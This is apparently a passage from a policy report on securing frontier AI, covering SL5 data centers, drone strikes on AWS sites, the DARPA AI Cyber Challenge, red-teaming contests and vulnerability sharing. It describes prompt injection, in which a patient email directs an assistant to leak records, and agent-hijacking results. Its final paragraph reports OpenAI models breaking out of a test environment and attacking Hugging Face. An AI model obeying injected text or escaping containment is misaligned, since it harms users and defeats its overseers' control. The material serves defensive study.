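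### A facility built for the highest level

SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, is designed to defend against attackers who can combine all these routes. The fullest public design for it is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which is meant mainly for developers that use AI to automate their own research. Its secure network has no outside connection. Machines that handle the most sensitive weights sit inside that network, in smaller isolated networks called weight enclaves.

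| Part | Main requirements | Source of cost or delay |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Each enclave in one building, with a hardware cap on outbound data | Larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted drives |
| Building | Unbroken walls, double-door entrances, no wireless devices | Builders must plan for it from the start |
| Racks | Shielding against stray radio signals | Special enclosures for every rack that processes the weights |
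| Accelerators | Signed code only, encrypted links, resistance to tampering | New chip features take years |
| Staff | Five vetting levels, and at least two people in secure areas | Private vetting may not be enough |

Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The draft requires shielding that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, so that only one ten-billionth of their power escapes. It still lists how strong the shielding must be as an open question.

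The draft includes no total cost, but the two-person rule gives some idea of the staffing required. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person in a room around the clock takes 4.2 employees working 40 hours a week. Keeping two people there takes 8.4, before holidays and sick leave, and all of them need the highest level of vetting. For comparison, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's staff worked in security or related roles in May 2025.

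The group's target of reaching SL5 within six months of a decision depends on having the buildings, chips and vetted staff ready beforehand. A company starting from an ordinary data center would take much longer, because it cannot add these at short notice. MATS, a research training program, reports that Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier developers, which should produce better estimates.

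A less ambitious facility could come sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a site that only runs finished models, with data diodes, strict separation between its parts and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as designed. With fixed software and limited connections, it would do much less than an ordinary data center. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND says operators could build it today with proven technology, although it judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The next step is detailed design and prototyping, so RAND's claim that the site can be built today has yet to be tested in practice.

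Official standards are at an earlier stage, and none exists yet for SL5. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft that reviews threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations. A NIST workshop the same month (NIST, 2026) had sessions on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from CAISI. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* proposes writing a standard in phases, starting with current best practices and moving up to levels that could stop sophisticated state attackers.

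### Would isolation slow research?

The main objection to SL5 is that it would slow researchers down. They would lose direct access to the internet, and new code and data would have to go through screening. Inside a weight enclave, they could not write and run code interactively, because only tested and signed programs may run there. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that protecting research ideas from the most capable states could mean restricting remote work, travel and communication. A company that accepts these limits could fall behind rivals that do not.

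Training across several sites would suffer most. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that separate enclaves could exchange their updates once a day on physical drives. If one training step takes ten seconds, each enclave would run 8,640 steps between exchanges, and nobody has shown that frontier training would work well that way.

Supporters reply that most research can happen outside the enclaves. In the SL5 draft, researchers and AI agents can test new code in confined areas of the wider secure network, while the model that directs the experiments stays in an enclave. If 10,000 copies of a model each wrote 50 tokens per second, at about four bytes per token, their output would need 16 megabits per second. If nine-tenths of that output were reasoning that nobody outside needs, the enclave could discard it and send the remaining 1.6 megabits per second. Copying out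 an uncompressed terabyte at that speed would take about 58 days.

This works well for research in which AI systems run most of the experiments, but less well for people who study what happens inside a model, because they need the weights themselves. Many of them are trying to find out whether the model is safe, so a developer that adopts SL5, the strictest security level, should give them enough vetted staff and fast code reviews. Otherwise, the security could slow safety work along with everything else.

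A second reply is that companies do not need to isolate themselves yet. They can build suitable facilities now, work normally, and disconnect them from outside networks when a model becomes dangerous or valuable enough. This avoids years of slower research, but someone has to decide when to switch, and competition will always give companies a reason to wait. A state that has already copied the weights, or left itself a way in through the building controls, will lose little when the company disconnects. Companies would do better to set the conditions for switching in advance and to search the site for intruders before moving their most valuable models in.

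## Physical attack and the choice of where to build

Disconnecting a data center from outside networks does not protect it from physical attack. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, calls this the first time military action disrupted a major American tech company's services.

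### The strikes on Amazon

On February 28, US and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran responded by firing drones and missiles at Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Problems at Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) began the next day at 4:51 p.m. local time, based on the start time in Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). A site in Bahrain lost power the following morning.

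Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the regular updates posted by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Drones hit two AWS facilities in the UAE directly, and another struck close to a facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from fire suppression did further damage. Customers in both countries had trouble with rented servers, file storage, databases and the web page for managing their accounts.

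Another strike hit Amazon's operation in Bahrain in April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened American technology companies by name (Daily Sabah, *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*). On July 21 the Guard claimed that its cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure there. Amazon, Bahrain and the United States had not responded when *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Kamiar, 2026) reported the claim.

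Iran probably meant to hit the data centers. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, calls this highly likely for the UAE sites, because Iran had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data center is large. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

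AWS's forecasts for Bahrain grew steadily worse.

| Date in 2026 | AWS's forecast for Bahrain |
|---|---|
| March 2, morning | Many hours |
| March 2, afternoon | At least a day |
| March 3 | A "prolonged" recovery |
| April 30 | Several months |
| September 15 | No recovery of data held only there; next update in early 2027 |

The April strike partly explains this, but AWS had given up on a quick recovery within a day of the first strike. In one of its three UAE zones, it has lost the data that was not stored anywhere else, and it is still working on the other two zones.

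### Why some backups failed

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centers with separate power and cooling. If one zone burns down, customers can switch to another nearby. This works well when accidents are independent. If each of three zones had a 1 percent chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. But suppose instead there is a 1 percent chance of a war in which each zone has a 50 percent chance of being destroyed. The chance of losing all three is then 0.01 × 0.5³, or one in 800.

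AWS said the damage from the Iranian strikes in Bahrain affected several zones and exceeded what its redundancy was designed to withstand (Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026)). On March 2, before the second strike, AWS advised customers to switch to its other zones in Bahrain. The software company Kong tried, but found that critical AWS services were not responding there (Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026)).

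Backups in other regions worked much better. AWS said most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy. Customers in Bahrain had about a month to do this between the first strike and the April strike, which took the whole region offline. After that, MongoDB told its customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that workloads there could not be moved or backed up.

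Some organizations may not have been free to leave, because data localization laws can require them to keep certain records inside a country. Such laws make it harder for foreign states to demand the data, but they also make a total loss more likely. One solution is to let organizations store encrypted copies abroad and keep the keys at home, with spare keys at an embassy.

### Why a training cluster is harder to protect

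The strikes are weak evidence about the risks to AI training sites. Amazon's Gulf regions, which opened in 2019 and 2022, sell general cloud services, and none of these accounts mentions damage to a frontier training cluster or theft of weights. An outage at a training site would be less harmful in one respect, because it would not cut off AI services that users such as hospitals rely on. The developer could also resume training from the last checkpoint if it had a copy elsewhere and enough machines to run it.

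Finding those machines is the difficult part. The first phase of Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, would use 200 megawatts, enough for about 1,400 servers with a total of 100,000 NVIDIA chips, according to an estimate in The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026*. The full gigawatt would therefore power about 7,000 servers at 140 kilowatts each. No developer can move them at short notice, because few other buildings have the power and cooling to run them.

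Soliman puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing at $30 billion to $50 billion, so most companies cannot afford a standby copy of the whole cluster. If a $40 billion cluster has a useful life of five years, leaving it idle for six months wastes $4 billion, not counting the cost of repairs.

A cluster of this size is also hard to hide. Nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat, so it needs large outdoor cooling equipment. It needs high-voltage lines and a substation too, and all of this is visible from above. Destroying the transformers, generators or cooling equipment can shut down the whole cluster, even if the attack doesn't hit the chips.

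### Defending the site

Some of the available defenses protect the building, while others limit what its owner loses if it is destroyed.

| Defense | What it helps against | Who could pay | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards, fences and blast walls | Intruders, vehicles, flying debris | The operator | The operator, on its own land |
| Air defense | Drones and missiles | The host government, perhaps through a charge on the operator | Mainly the host country's armed forces |
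| Spare power and cooling | A failed grid or a damaged transformer | The operator | The operator, with building and fuel permits |
| Several training sites | The loss of any one site | The developer and its investors | Planning and grid authorities at each site |
| Copies of weights elsewhere | The permanent loss of a model | The developer | The developer, within export and data laws |

Guards and fences stop people, and an earth bank or concrete wall can stop fragments from a near miss, but none of these will reliably stop a direct hit. The UAE is considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. These would protect the chips well, but their heat would still have to reach the surface, so an attacker could target the cooling equipment instead.

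Soliman writes that Gulf states could either give each group of data centers its own air defenses or rely on the national system that protects cities and bases. Dedicated defenses are easier to concentrate on a few valuable places, while national coverage also protects the surrounding power grid. Soliman concludes from the war's interception figures that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible". By May 6, Iran had launched 5,208 drones, and 253, or about 5 percent, had hit something.

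Those figures are less comforting for the owner of a single site. If 20 drones attack it and each has a 5 percent chance of getting through, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. In Bahrain, a drone that landed near a facility put it out of action. A well-defended site could do better than the national average, but a determined attacker could send more drones. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) expresses doubt that even costly defenses would reliably stop a sustained attack by swarms of cheap drones.

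Companies usually have to rely on the government to stop drones. In the United States, federal law treats drones as aircraft, so a security guard who shoots one down could face prosecution, and jamming its radio signal is generally illegal too. Congress allows only certain federal agencies and, more recently, specially trained state and local police to do these things. Data-center operators can install sensors that detect drones, but they need an agreement with someone who is legally allowed to respond.

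Backup power equipment is a more practical investment. Generators and batteries can keep a cluster running for a while after an attack on the grid, if one drone cannot destroy both the main supply and the backup. Spare transformers are particularly useful because new ones can take years to arrive, and a spare costs far less than leaving billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

Splitting a training run between sites limits the damage from any one attack, such as a drone strike. With four equal sites, a developer that loses one keeps three-quarters of its computing power. But exchanging updates between sites slows training, and keeping extra copies of the weights gives spies more chances to steal them.

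### Keeping a spare copy of the weights

Storing copies of the weights is by far the cheapest protection. A terabyte of weights fits on a single drive, so a developer can keep several copies in different countries. Encryption stops a thief from using a stolen copy, but the developer must then make sure the key also survives.

It can do this by splitting the key into shares, any two of which are enough to recover it. Suppose the key is the number 42. The developer picks a second secret number, say 5, and calculates

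share = 42 + 5 × n

for n = 1, 2 and 3. The three shares are 47, 52 and 57, and each goes to a different site. Anyone with the first two can see that the shares rise by 5 each time, subtract 5 from 47 and recover 42. Someone with only one share cannot work out the key, because a different second number would give the same share for a different key. (Real systems use much larger numbers and a kind of arithmetic in which a single share reveals nothing at all.) The developer can lose any one site and still recover the key, and a thief has to break into two sites to get it.

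A site that strictly limits outbound data could not send these backups over the network in a reasonable time, so it would have to move them on encrypted drives under guard. With weekly trips, it would lose at most about a week of training.

### The British designation

Governments can make some of this easier by deciding in advance which sites they will help first. The UK did so in September 2024, when it designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, the status that some Americans want for AI. This gave operators a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and better coordination with the emergency services during an incident, but it did not create security duties.

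Those duties are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, the bill covers most data centers of at least one megawatt, but the threshold is ten megawatts for those that serve only their owner. Operators would have to manage risks to their services, notify the authorities of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours. For the most serious breaches of these duties, they could be fined up to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

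These rules would help officials learn quickly that a site is down and what depends on it, but they would not pay for a second site or provide air defense. So far, the designation has mainly brought the government and operators into closer contact, which is useful in an emergency but does little to make the buildings harder to damage.

### Which work belongs abroad?

An American developer could avoid the Gulf's risks by building only at home, but Brookings explains that this may be difficult. A large AI data center needs a huge amount of power, and connecting it to the grid can take years in some parts of the United States. Residents often object to the effects on electricity prices, water and land, and some counties have stopped approving new data centers. Other countries offer cheap energy, faster permits and subsidies.

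Brookings sorts the risks of building abroad into four categories: theft and sabotage, foreign law, dependency, and physical attack. A host government may have the legal power to demand data or change how a site operates. It can also gain influence over the United States if American companies come to rely on sites that would be slow and expensive to replace. Brookings compares this reliance, with some reservations, to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. It could also lead Washington to promise military protection for the sites, which would leave American taxpayers paying part of the cost of a private investment.

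It proposes deciding separately for each kind of work and each country. The August paper only sets out the questions, and Brookings plans to develop a framework over the following nine months. Google's charitable arm supports the project, and Google has a large stake in where data centers can be built. Brookings says its authors' views are their own.

Training can take place almost anywhere, so a developer gains little from doing it near foreign customers. Location matters more for serving a finished model, because distance delays each reply. Soliman estimates that a round trip to South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds from the Gulf and 150 to 200 from the US East Coast, and says this difference makes nearby servers essential.

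That overstates the benefit for many uses. If a discharge letter takes ten seconds to write, using a server in the Gulf would shorten the wait by less than 2 percent. The difference matters more in a spoken conversation, or when an agent makes hundreds of short requests in a row. Developers could therefore run voice services in the Gulf on smaller models and handle less time-sensitive requests elsewhere, keeping their most valuable model weights out of the region.

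Whether military and commercial customers should share a data center is a separate decision. Defense.info argues that sharing has become a liability because a site that contributes to military activity may be a lawful target. Iran gave Amazon's military links as its reason for attacking, so a hospital's or bank's data would be safer in a building without such links. Separation would help less against an attacker that ignores the laws of war or does not know what a building contains.

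### Renting space next to a rival

Theft is possible even when the host government is not hostile. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, point to colocation, in which several companies rent space for their servers in the same building and share its power, cooling and network connections. A Chinese company could rent space near an American one, enter as a customer, and plant a listening device or tamper with hardware. Researchers have shown that cheap equipment can defeat some memory encryption once an attacker has physical access to the server.

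American and Chinese companies increasingly operate in the same markets. Caixin's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes how Chinese cloud and server companies are expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. In Malaysia, counts of the big cloud companies' own sites suggest a balance between the two countries. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom*, from the Singapore research institute ISEAS, says these counts understate the Chinese presence because they leave out colocation, in which companies rent space in data centers owned by others.

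How much a spy gains from being a tenant depends on the building. Colocation companies commonly keep each customer's servers in locked cages, so a tenant's badge does not open a rival's racks. But a tenant has a legitimate reason to be in the building, and can learn the guards' routines and get to know technicians who work on everyone's equipment. Shah and Feldman open with the example of a Chinese-owned data facility that US officials shut down in 2024 because it was near a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. The example shows that officials take proximity seriously, but it is not a case of one tenant stealing from another.

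American law has no simple remedy for the risk from other tenants, because the United States has no single set of rules for data centers, as Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) explains. Reviews of foreign investment in the United States would not normally cover a Malaysian landlord that rents to both an American and a Chinese company. A developer can protect itself by renting a whole building or requiring the landlord to disclose the other tenants and give notice of new ones. Renting the whole building is the better choice for frontier model weights, because a tenant can hide its real owner behind a shell company.

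### The Gulf projects

The largest test of these ideas is in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, where President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build frontier AI data centers. The UAE's planned campus would eventually use five gigawatts of power, and Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt. Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030.

Construction of the UAE data campus has moved faster than the security terms. A month after the US-UAE deal was announced, it was still unfinished because of security concerns, according to a Reuters report in The New Arab (*US-UAE multi-billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*). By October builders were at work, but the US had still not defined its rules for exporting advanced chips (Semafor, *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape*, 2025).

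In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized chip sales to G42, the Emirati company behind the campus, and to Humain. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. At 140 kilowatts for every 72 chips, 35,000 would draw about 68 megawatts, or a third of the power of Stargate UAE's first phase. Approving sales in small batches makes sense because it lets Commerce check how a buyer behaves before approving more.

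The announcement described the two buyers' conditions in the same general terms, so it does not show whether one project is more secure than the other. It did not specify who may enter the buildings, whether frontier weights may be stored there, or who would defend the sites against air attack. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the UAE campus but had not signed a lease by September 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware. It can therefore still insist on answers about security before signing.

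Security depends as much on who operates the computers as on who owns them. The Institute for Progress argues that cloud services run by American companies are more secure than sales of hardware alone. An American operator can investigate customers, install security updates and close accounts. But the operator still depends on the host country for power, police and permission to stay, so the host keeps some influence even when the operator controls the software.

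### What refusal would cost

Supporters of building data centers abroad fear that strict limits would weaken the United States and its partners. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy argue in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that computing power will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. If electricity shortages delay American data centers by years, capacity in friendly countries could fill the gap. But this argument supports building in allied democracies more than in the Gulf monarchies, which have energy and capital to offer but are within range of Iranian missiles.

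Working with the Gulf could also give the United States influence there, because a country that relies on American chips and software has a reason to accept American security rules. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended continuing to develop secure data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep the two countries from overtaking the United States in computing power. However, Gulf states also gain influence over the United States once American companies rely on those data centers.

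A partner that Washington turns away might buy from China instead. The Baker Institute (2025) cites the African Union's headquarters in Ethiopia, which Chinese firms built. In January 2017, according to Le Monde, technicians noticed that the servers there were unusually busy between midnight and 2 a.m. every night. Investigators found that the servers were sending large amounts of data to Shanghai. Chinese AI data centers across the Gulf could create similar risks for the governments, banks and hospitals that use them, including any that share information with the United States.

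That risk justifies offering partners something, but not accepting weak terms. In May 2026, two months after the strikes, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said his country was "all in on American tech" and was not hedging. A partner this committed is unlikely to turn to China over a demand for American operators, outside inspections and proper air defense. Until those terms are in place, developers should use Gulf sites to serve models whose theft or loss they could tolerate, and train their most capable models elsewhere.

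## Public-private cyber challenges

Attackers can exploit flaws in a data center's software even if guards and air defenses protect the building. A government can hire a company to look for these flaws, but it must choose the company before it knows which approach works. In a prize contest, many teams try different approaches to the same problem, and the government can compare them using a common score. The rules can also require entrants to publish their tools.

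The best-documented example is the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, organized it with ARPA-H, DARPA's counterpart for health. Teams built AI systems that find and repair flaws in ordinary software without human help. The contest did not test the security of the AI systems themselves.

### The task and the prizes

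Forty-two teams entered, and the seven best in the August 2024 semifinal each won $2 million and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024). The top three finalists later received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The semifinal prizes gave all the finalists money for another year of work, which a single prize at the end would not have done.

For the final, each team had up to $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial AI models, so no team could win it by outspending the others. The systems ran on their own for about 143 hours.

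Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), some of whom competed in the final or helped organize it, give the fullest account of it in *SoK*. The scored tasks used 24 open-source programs of 16,000 to 4.9 million lines, including curl, which transfers data over the internet, and Wireshark, which examines network traffic. The organizers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java programs. They wrote most of them by hand, basing them on old flaws rather than reusing the originals, because the originals and their fixes might have been in the AI models' training data. Thirty-three flaws could be anywhere in a program, and the other 30 were in a recent change to its code.

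| Submission | What it contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | An input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A code change that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Report check | A verdict on whether an automated warning is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | A link between the proof, patch or report for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The points reflected how much of a developer's time each item saved. A patch earned three times as many points as a proof because a developer given only a proof still has to write the repair. Teams lost points for a wrong link in a bundle because it wastes time. They got full points for submitting immediately and half for submitting at the deadline.

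Wrong submissions also reduced a team's total for each task. The published figures fit a simple formula, where w is the share of submissions that were wrong:

penalty = w⁴

A team with 10 percent of its submissions wrong lost almost none of its score. A team with half wrong lost 6 percent, and one with 60 percent wrong lost 13 percent. Teams could therefore take some risks, but not submit large numbers of guesses. Theori, a security company, lost 16.3 points this way and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits.

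The semifinal exposed a mistake in the rules. A team could score for a patch only if its own system had first proved that the flaw existed, which hurt systems that were good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organizers tested each patch against every team's proofs.

### From code to a tested patch

The winner was Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, describe its system. Suppose a program that reads medical images reserves 64 bytes for the patient's name but copies as many bytes as the file supplies. A longer name overwrites neighboring memory, which could let an attacker take over the program. ATLANTIS would handle this flaw roughly as follows:

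1. It builds the program with extra checks that stop it when it misuses memory. It also finds the harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs to particular functions.
2. It runs fuzzers, tools that try huge numbers of altered inputs and keep the ones that reach new parts of the code. Random changes rarely produce a valid image file, so language models read the code and write scripts that do.
3. When a file with an overlong name crashes the program, ATLANTIS reruns it in a copy of the organizers' setup and discards it if it repeats an earlier crash. If the task concerns a recent change, it also checks that the older version does not crash.
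4. Several AI repair agents look for the cause and write patches. The system rebuilds the program, replays the file and runs the program's own tests. If a step fails, an agent can use the error message to try again.
5. ATLANTIS submits the proof and the patch, and links them in a bundle.

Incomplete logs from the final show that 118 of 1,003 candidate proofs passed verification, as did 41 of 47 patches. Without the checks in step 3, developers would have had to sort through hundreds of useless reports.

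### The results

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and patched 43 (68 percent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal, systems found 37 percent and patched 25 percent. Patches took 45 minutes on average. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws, and some documents still use that total.

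The teams together found 54 flaws, while Team Atlanta alone found 43, which supports the case for trying many approaches at once.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, patch, report check or bundle as a task, so this is not the average cost of a repair. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 flaws they patched (43 planted and 11 real). The cost per flaw is higher partly because several teams often repaired the same one. Neither figure includes the prizes or two years of development.

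The common score was a poor guide to which techniques work best, because several systems broke down. Wireshark's test files needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed the systems that finished second and third. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques could have finished in the top three if it had run reliably. They suggest that future organizers enter simple systems of their own for comparison and record more of what each system does.

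### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

Organizers plant flaws so that they know how many there are to find. Nobody knows how many real flaws the 24 programs contained, so the 18 found could be most of them or very few.

Some of the planted flaws were also easier than real ones. A few were backdoors labeled with the word "flag", which a repair agent only had to delete. The code changes that contained planted flaws were at most 1,407 lines long, while those without were at least 3,200, so in principle a system could have told them apart by length alone.

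DARPA reports similar success on planted flaws in C and Java, but all 11 patches for real flaws were for Java programs. The teams also found six real flaws in C but patched none of them, though the program's maintainers fixed one independently. Six cases are too few to prove much, but they are a reason not to expect the 68 percent patch rate in everyday use.

### The released tools and the models of 2026

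All seven teams published their systems, as the rules required, but the contest had given no points for making them run anywhere else. Half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams". One of them, ATLANTIS, needed more than 20 cloud machines and depended on a contest environment that no longer existed.

To encourage adoption, DARPA and ARPA-H had offered another $1.4 million in prizes to teams that built their technology into software for critical infrastructure. Chin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, built a common platform that lets the systems run on a single computer with a spending limit. Their adapted version of ATLANTIS found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects. By April 2026, the Open Source Security Foundation had accepted the platform as an early-stage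 project, according to Georgia Tech (2026). A future contest could avoid much of this adaptation work by requiring every entry to run on an ordinary machine.

Meanwhile, general AI models caught up with the specialized repair systems. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a February 2026 test of ten combinations of coding tools and models on the same 63 flaws. The best fixed about 45 correctly, compared with 33 for a 2025 tool. The seven finalists together had patched 43, but they had to find the flaws first, while the coding tools received an input that triggered each crash. The test therefore does not contradict Team Atlanta's earlier conclusion that AI still needs traditional program analysis, at least for finding flaws. Even so, less than a year after the contest, a team repairing known flaws could get most of the benefit of a specialized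 system from an off-the-shelf tool. Companies have since released more specialized models, such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI designed to find and patch flaws (Johnson, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, 2026).

The flaws may stay useful longer than the systems. Researchers already use them to compare repair methods, and *Prism* (2026) reports fixing 77 of 92 flaws from the challenge. The flaws will become less useful as a test once the organizers publish all the details, because new models may learn the answers in training.

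Even with the best setup in the February test, about a fifth of the patches that passed every automated check were still wrong. In the medical-image example, an agent might reserve 128 bytes for the name instead of 64. The original file would no longer crash the program and the tests would pass, but a name of 200 bytes would still overwrite memory. More often, wrong patches changed something the program was supposed to do. Letting an AI model choose among patches from three agents reduced the errors. DARPA's judges also reviewed patches by hand, because a contest that relied only on automated checks would pay for bad repairs.

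A correct patch helps only if someone installs it, and volunteers maintain many open-source programs. The curl project ended its bug bounty program after AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft filtered thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked reports for six projects.

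### Contests that attack AI systems

AI services rely on a lot of ordinary software, so making that software safer also protects them. But an attacker may instead manipulate the model. In the hospital example, a patient's email could contain hidden instructions for the AI assistant to send other patients' records to an outside address. This is called prompt injection, and there may be no faulty code to repair. The same text may also work once and fail the next time, so a contest has to measure how often an attack works.

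The AI Action Plan proposed a hackathon for this kind of testing. According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon would work with the Energy, Commerce and Homeland Security departments, among others, to invite outside experts to attack AI systems without doing damage and report what they find. The Pentagon had already used this approach for its ordinary computer systems in its Hack the Pentagon competition. A hackathon is well suited to finding tricks that work through a chat window, but much less suited to testing the protection of model weights, because few developers would let strangers attack the servers that hold them.

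Britain's AI Security Institute supported a public contest of this kind in 2025, run by the security company Gray Swan. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to manipulate 22 AI agents, and over 60,000 succeeded, or about one in 30. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Joint exercises can involve more sensitive techniques and models than public contests because the participants know and trust each other. In the joint red-team exercises (mock attacks) that NSPM-11 suggests, officials could use secret techniques and test unreleased models. However, outsiders may learn little, since the memorandum does not require anyone to publish the results.

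Some earlier joint work did become public. The AI Action Plan assigned the Commerce Department's CAISI to work with developers on security, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. In September 2025, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. In about half of attempts, an attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of the computer it was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day, but volunteer projects can rarely respond to bug reports that fast.

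Incident exercises mainly test how people respond. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings together agencies and companies, held two on AI in 2024 and used the lessons in a playbook published in January 2025. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented emergency. For example, an AI developer might discover that someone has altered a model used by hundreds of hospitals, and have to decide whether to switch it off, whom to warn and what evidence to keep. The White House memorandum defines AI incidents broadly enough to include accidental failures, so an exercise could also begin with a model that gives worse answers for no known reason. Organizers can time how long it takes to reach the right people, but participants who expect an emergency will probably react faster than they would to an unexpected one outside working hours.

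### A challenge for chips

Governments could also use a contest to test the hardware protections they hope to rely on. The organizers would need a different measure of success for each kind of protection. Counting crashes and patches would not work, because an attacker can read a protected server's memory without crashing anything.

| Protection | What the attackers would get | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
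| Confidential computing | A server with a secret file in protected memory | How much they recover, at what cost and in how many minutes |
| Attestation | A server on which they can install altered firmware | How often the check accepts it, and how often it rejects a sound server |
| Location verification | Chips in places known to the organizers | How often a chip passes for one in another country, and how often a truthful one fails |
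| Integrity of a running model | A server that is answering requests | How long they can change its answers before anyone notices |

The contest would need separate divisions for attackers on the network, administrators of the host machine and technicians who can open the server. Without the last division, a server could pass even if a cheap device attached to its memory wires could defeat it. Teams that propose defenses should have to report how much those defenses slow the server down.

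Repairs would be harder to score than in DARPA's contest. A software team can write a patch in 45 minutes, but a fix to memory encryption may need a new processor. Judges could give more points for a fix that works on existing machines, and withhold part of the prize until other teams have spent some months trying to break the fix.

Surviving the challenge would not prove a server safe. If 20 teams each had an independent 10 percent chance of finding a flaw, all of them would miss it 12 percent of the time. The teams would also be weaker than the attackers that governments worry about most. If a server withstood teams with the resources of RAND's third class of attacker, that would support a claim to SL3, but an intelligence service could still break in, and it would have no reason to enter a contest and reveal how.

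## Sharing vulnerabilities and threat information

The people who find a software flaw can rarely fix it themselves, so someone has to tell the software's maintainers, and then all its users, before attackers find out. AI has made this harder by finding flaws faster than people can repair them. In July 2026 the US government responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of flaws from many sources, checks and ranks them, and coordinates the fixes.

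### Flaws, attacks and AI incidents

The phrase "information sharing" covers three kinds of report that need different handling.

| | Software flaw | Sign of an attack | AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example from the hospital | The AI assistant's image reader mishandles long names | An unknown address downloads patient letters at night | The assistant starts leaving allergies out of letters |
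| Who needs to know | The maintainer, then every user | Other likely victims | The AI developer and its other customers |
| When to tell others | Usually once a fix exists | As soon as possible | As soon as possible, unless others could cause it on purpose |

Researchers usually keep a flaw secret until there is a fix, because anyone who reads a good description of it can try to exploit it. Signs of an attack, such as the attacker's internet address, need to be shared quickly because they may be useless within days if the attacker switches to another address. These two rules conflict when attackers are already using a flaw that has no fix. A public warning lets a hospital turn off an affected image reader, but it also helps other attackers find the flaw.

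One event can require all three reports. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, defenders needed to know about any flaws the models had used, the traces they had left on the servers, and how they had broken out of a testing environment.

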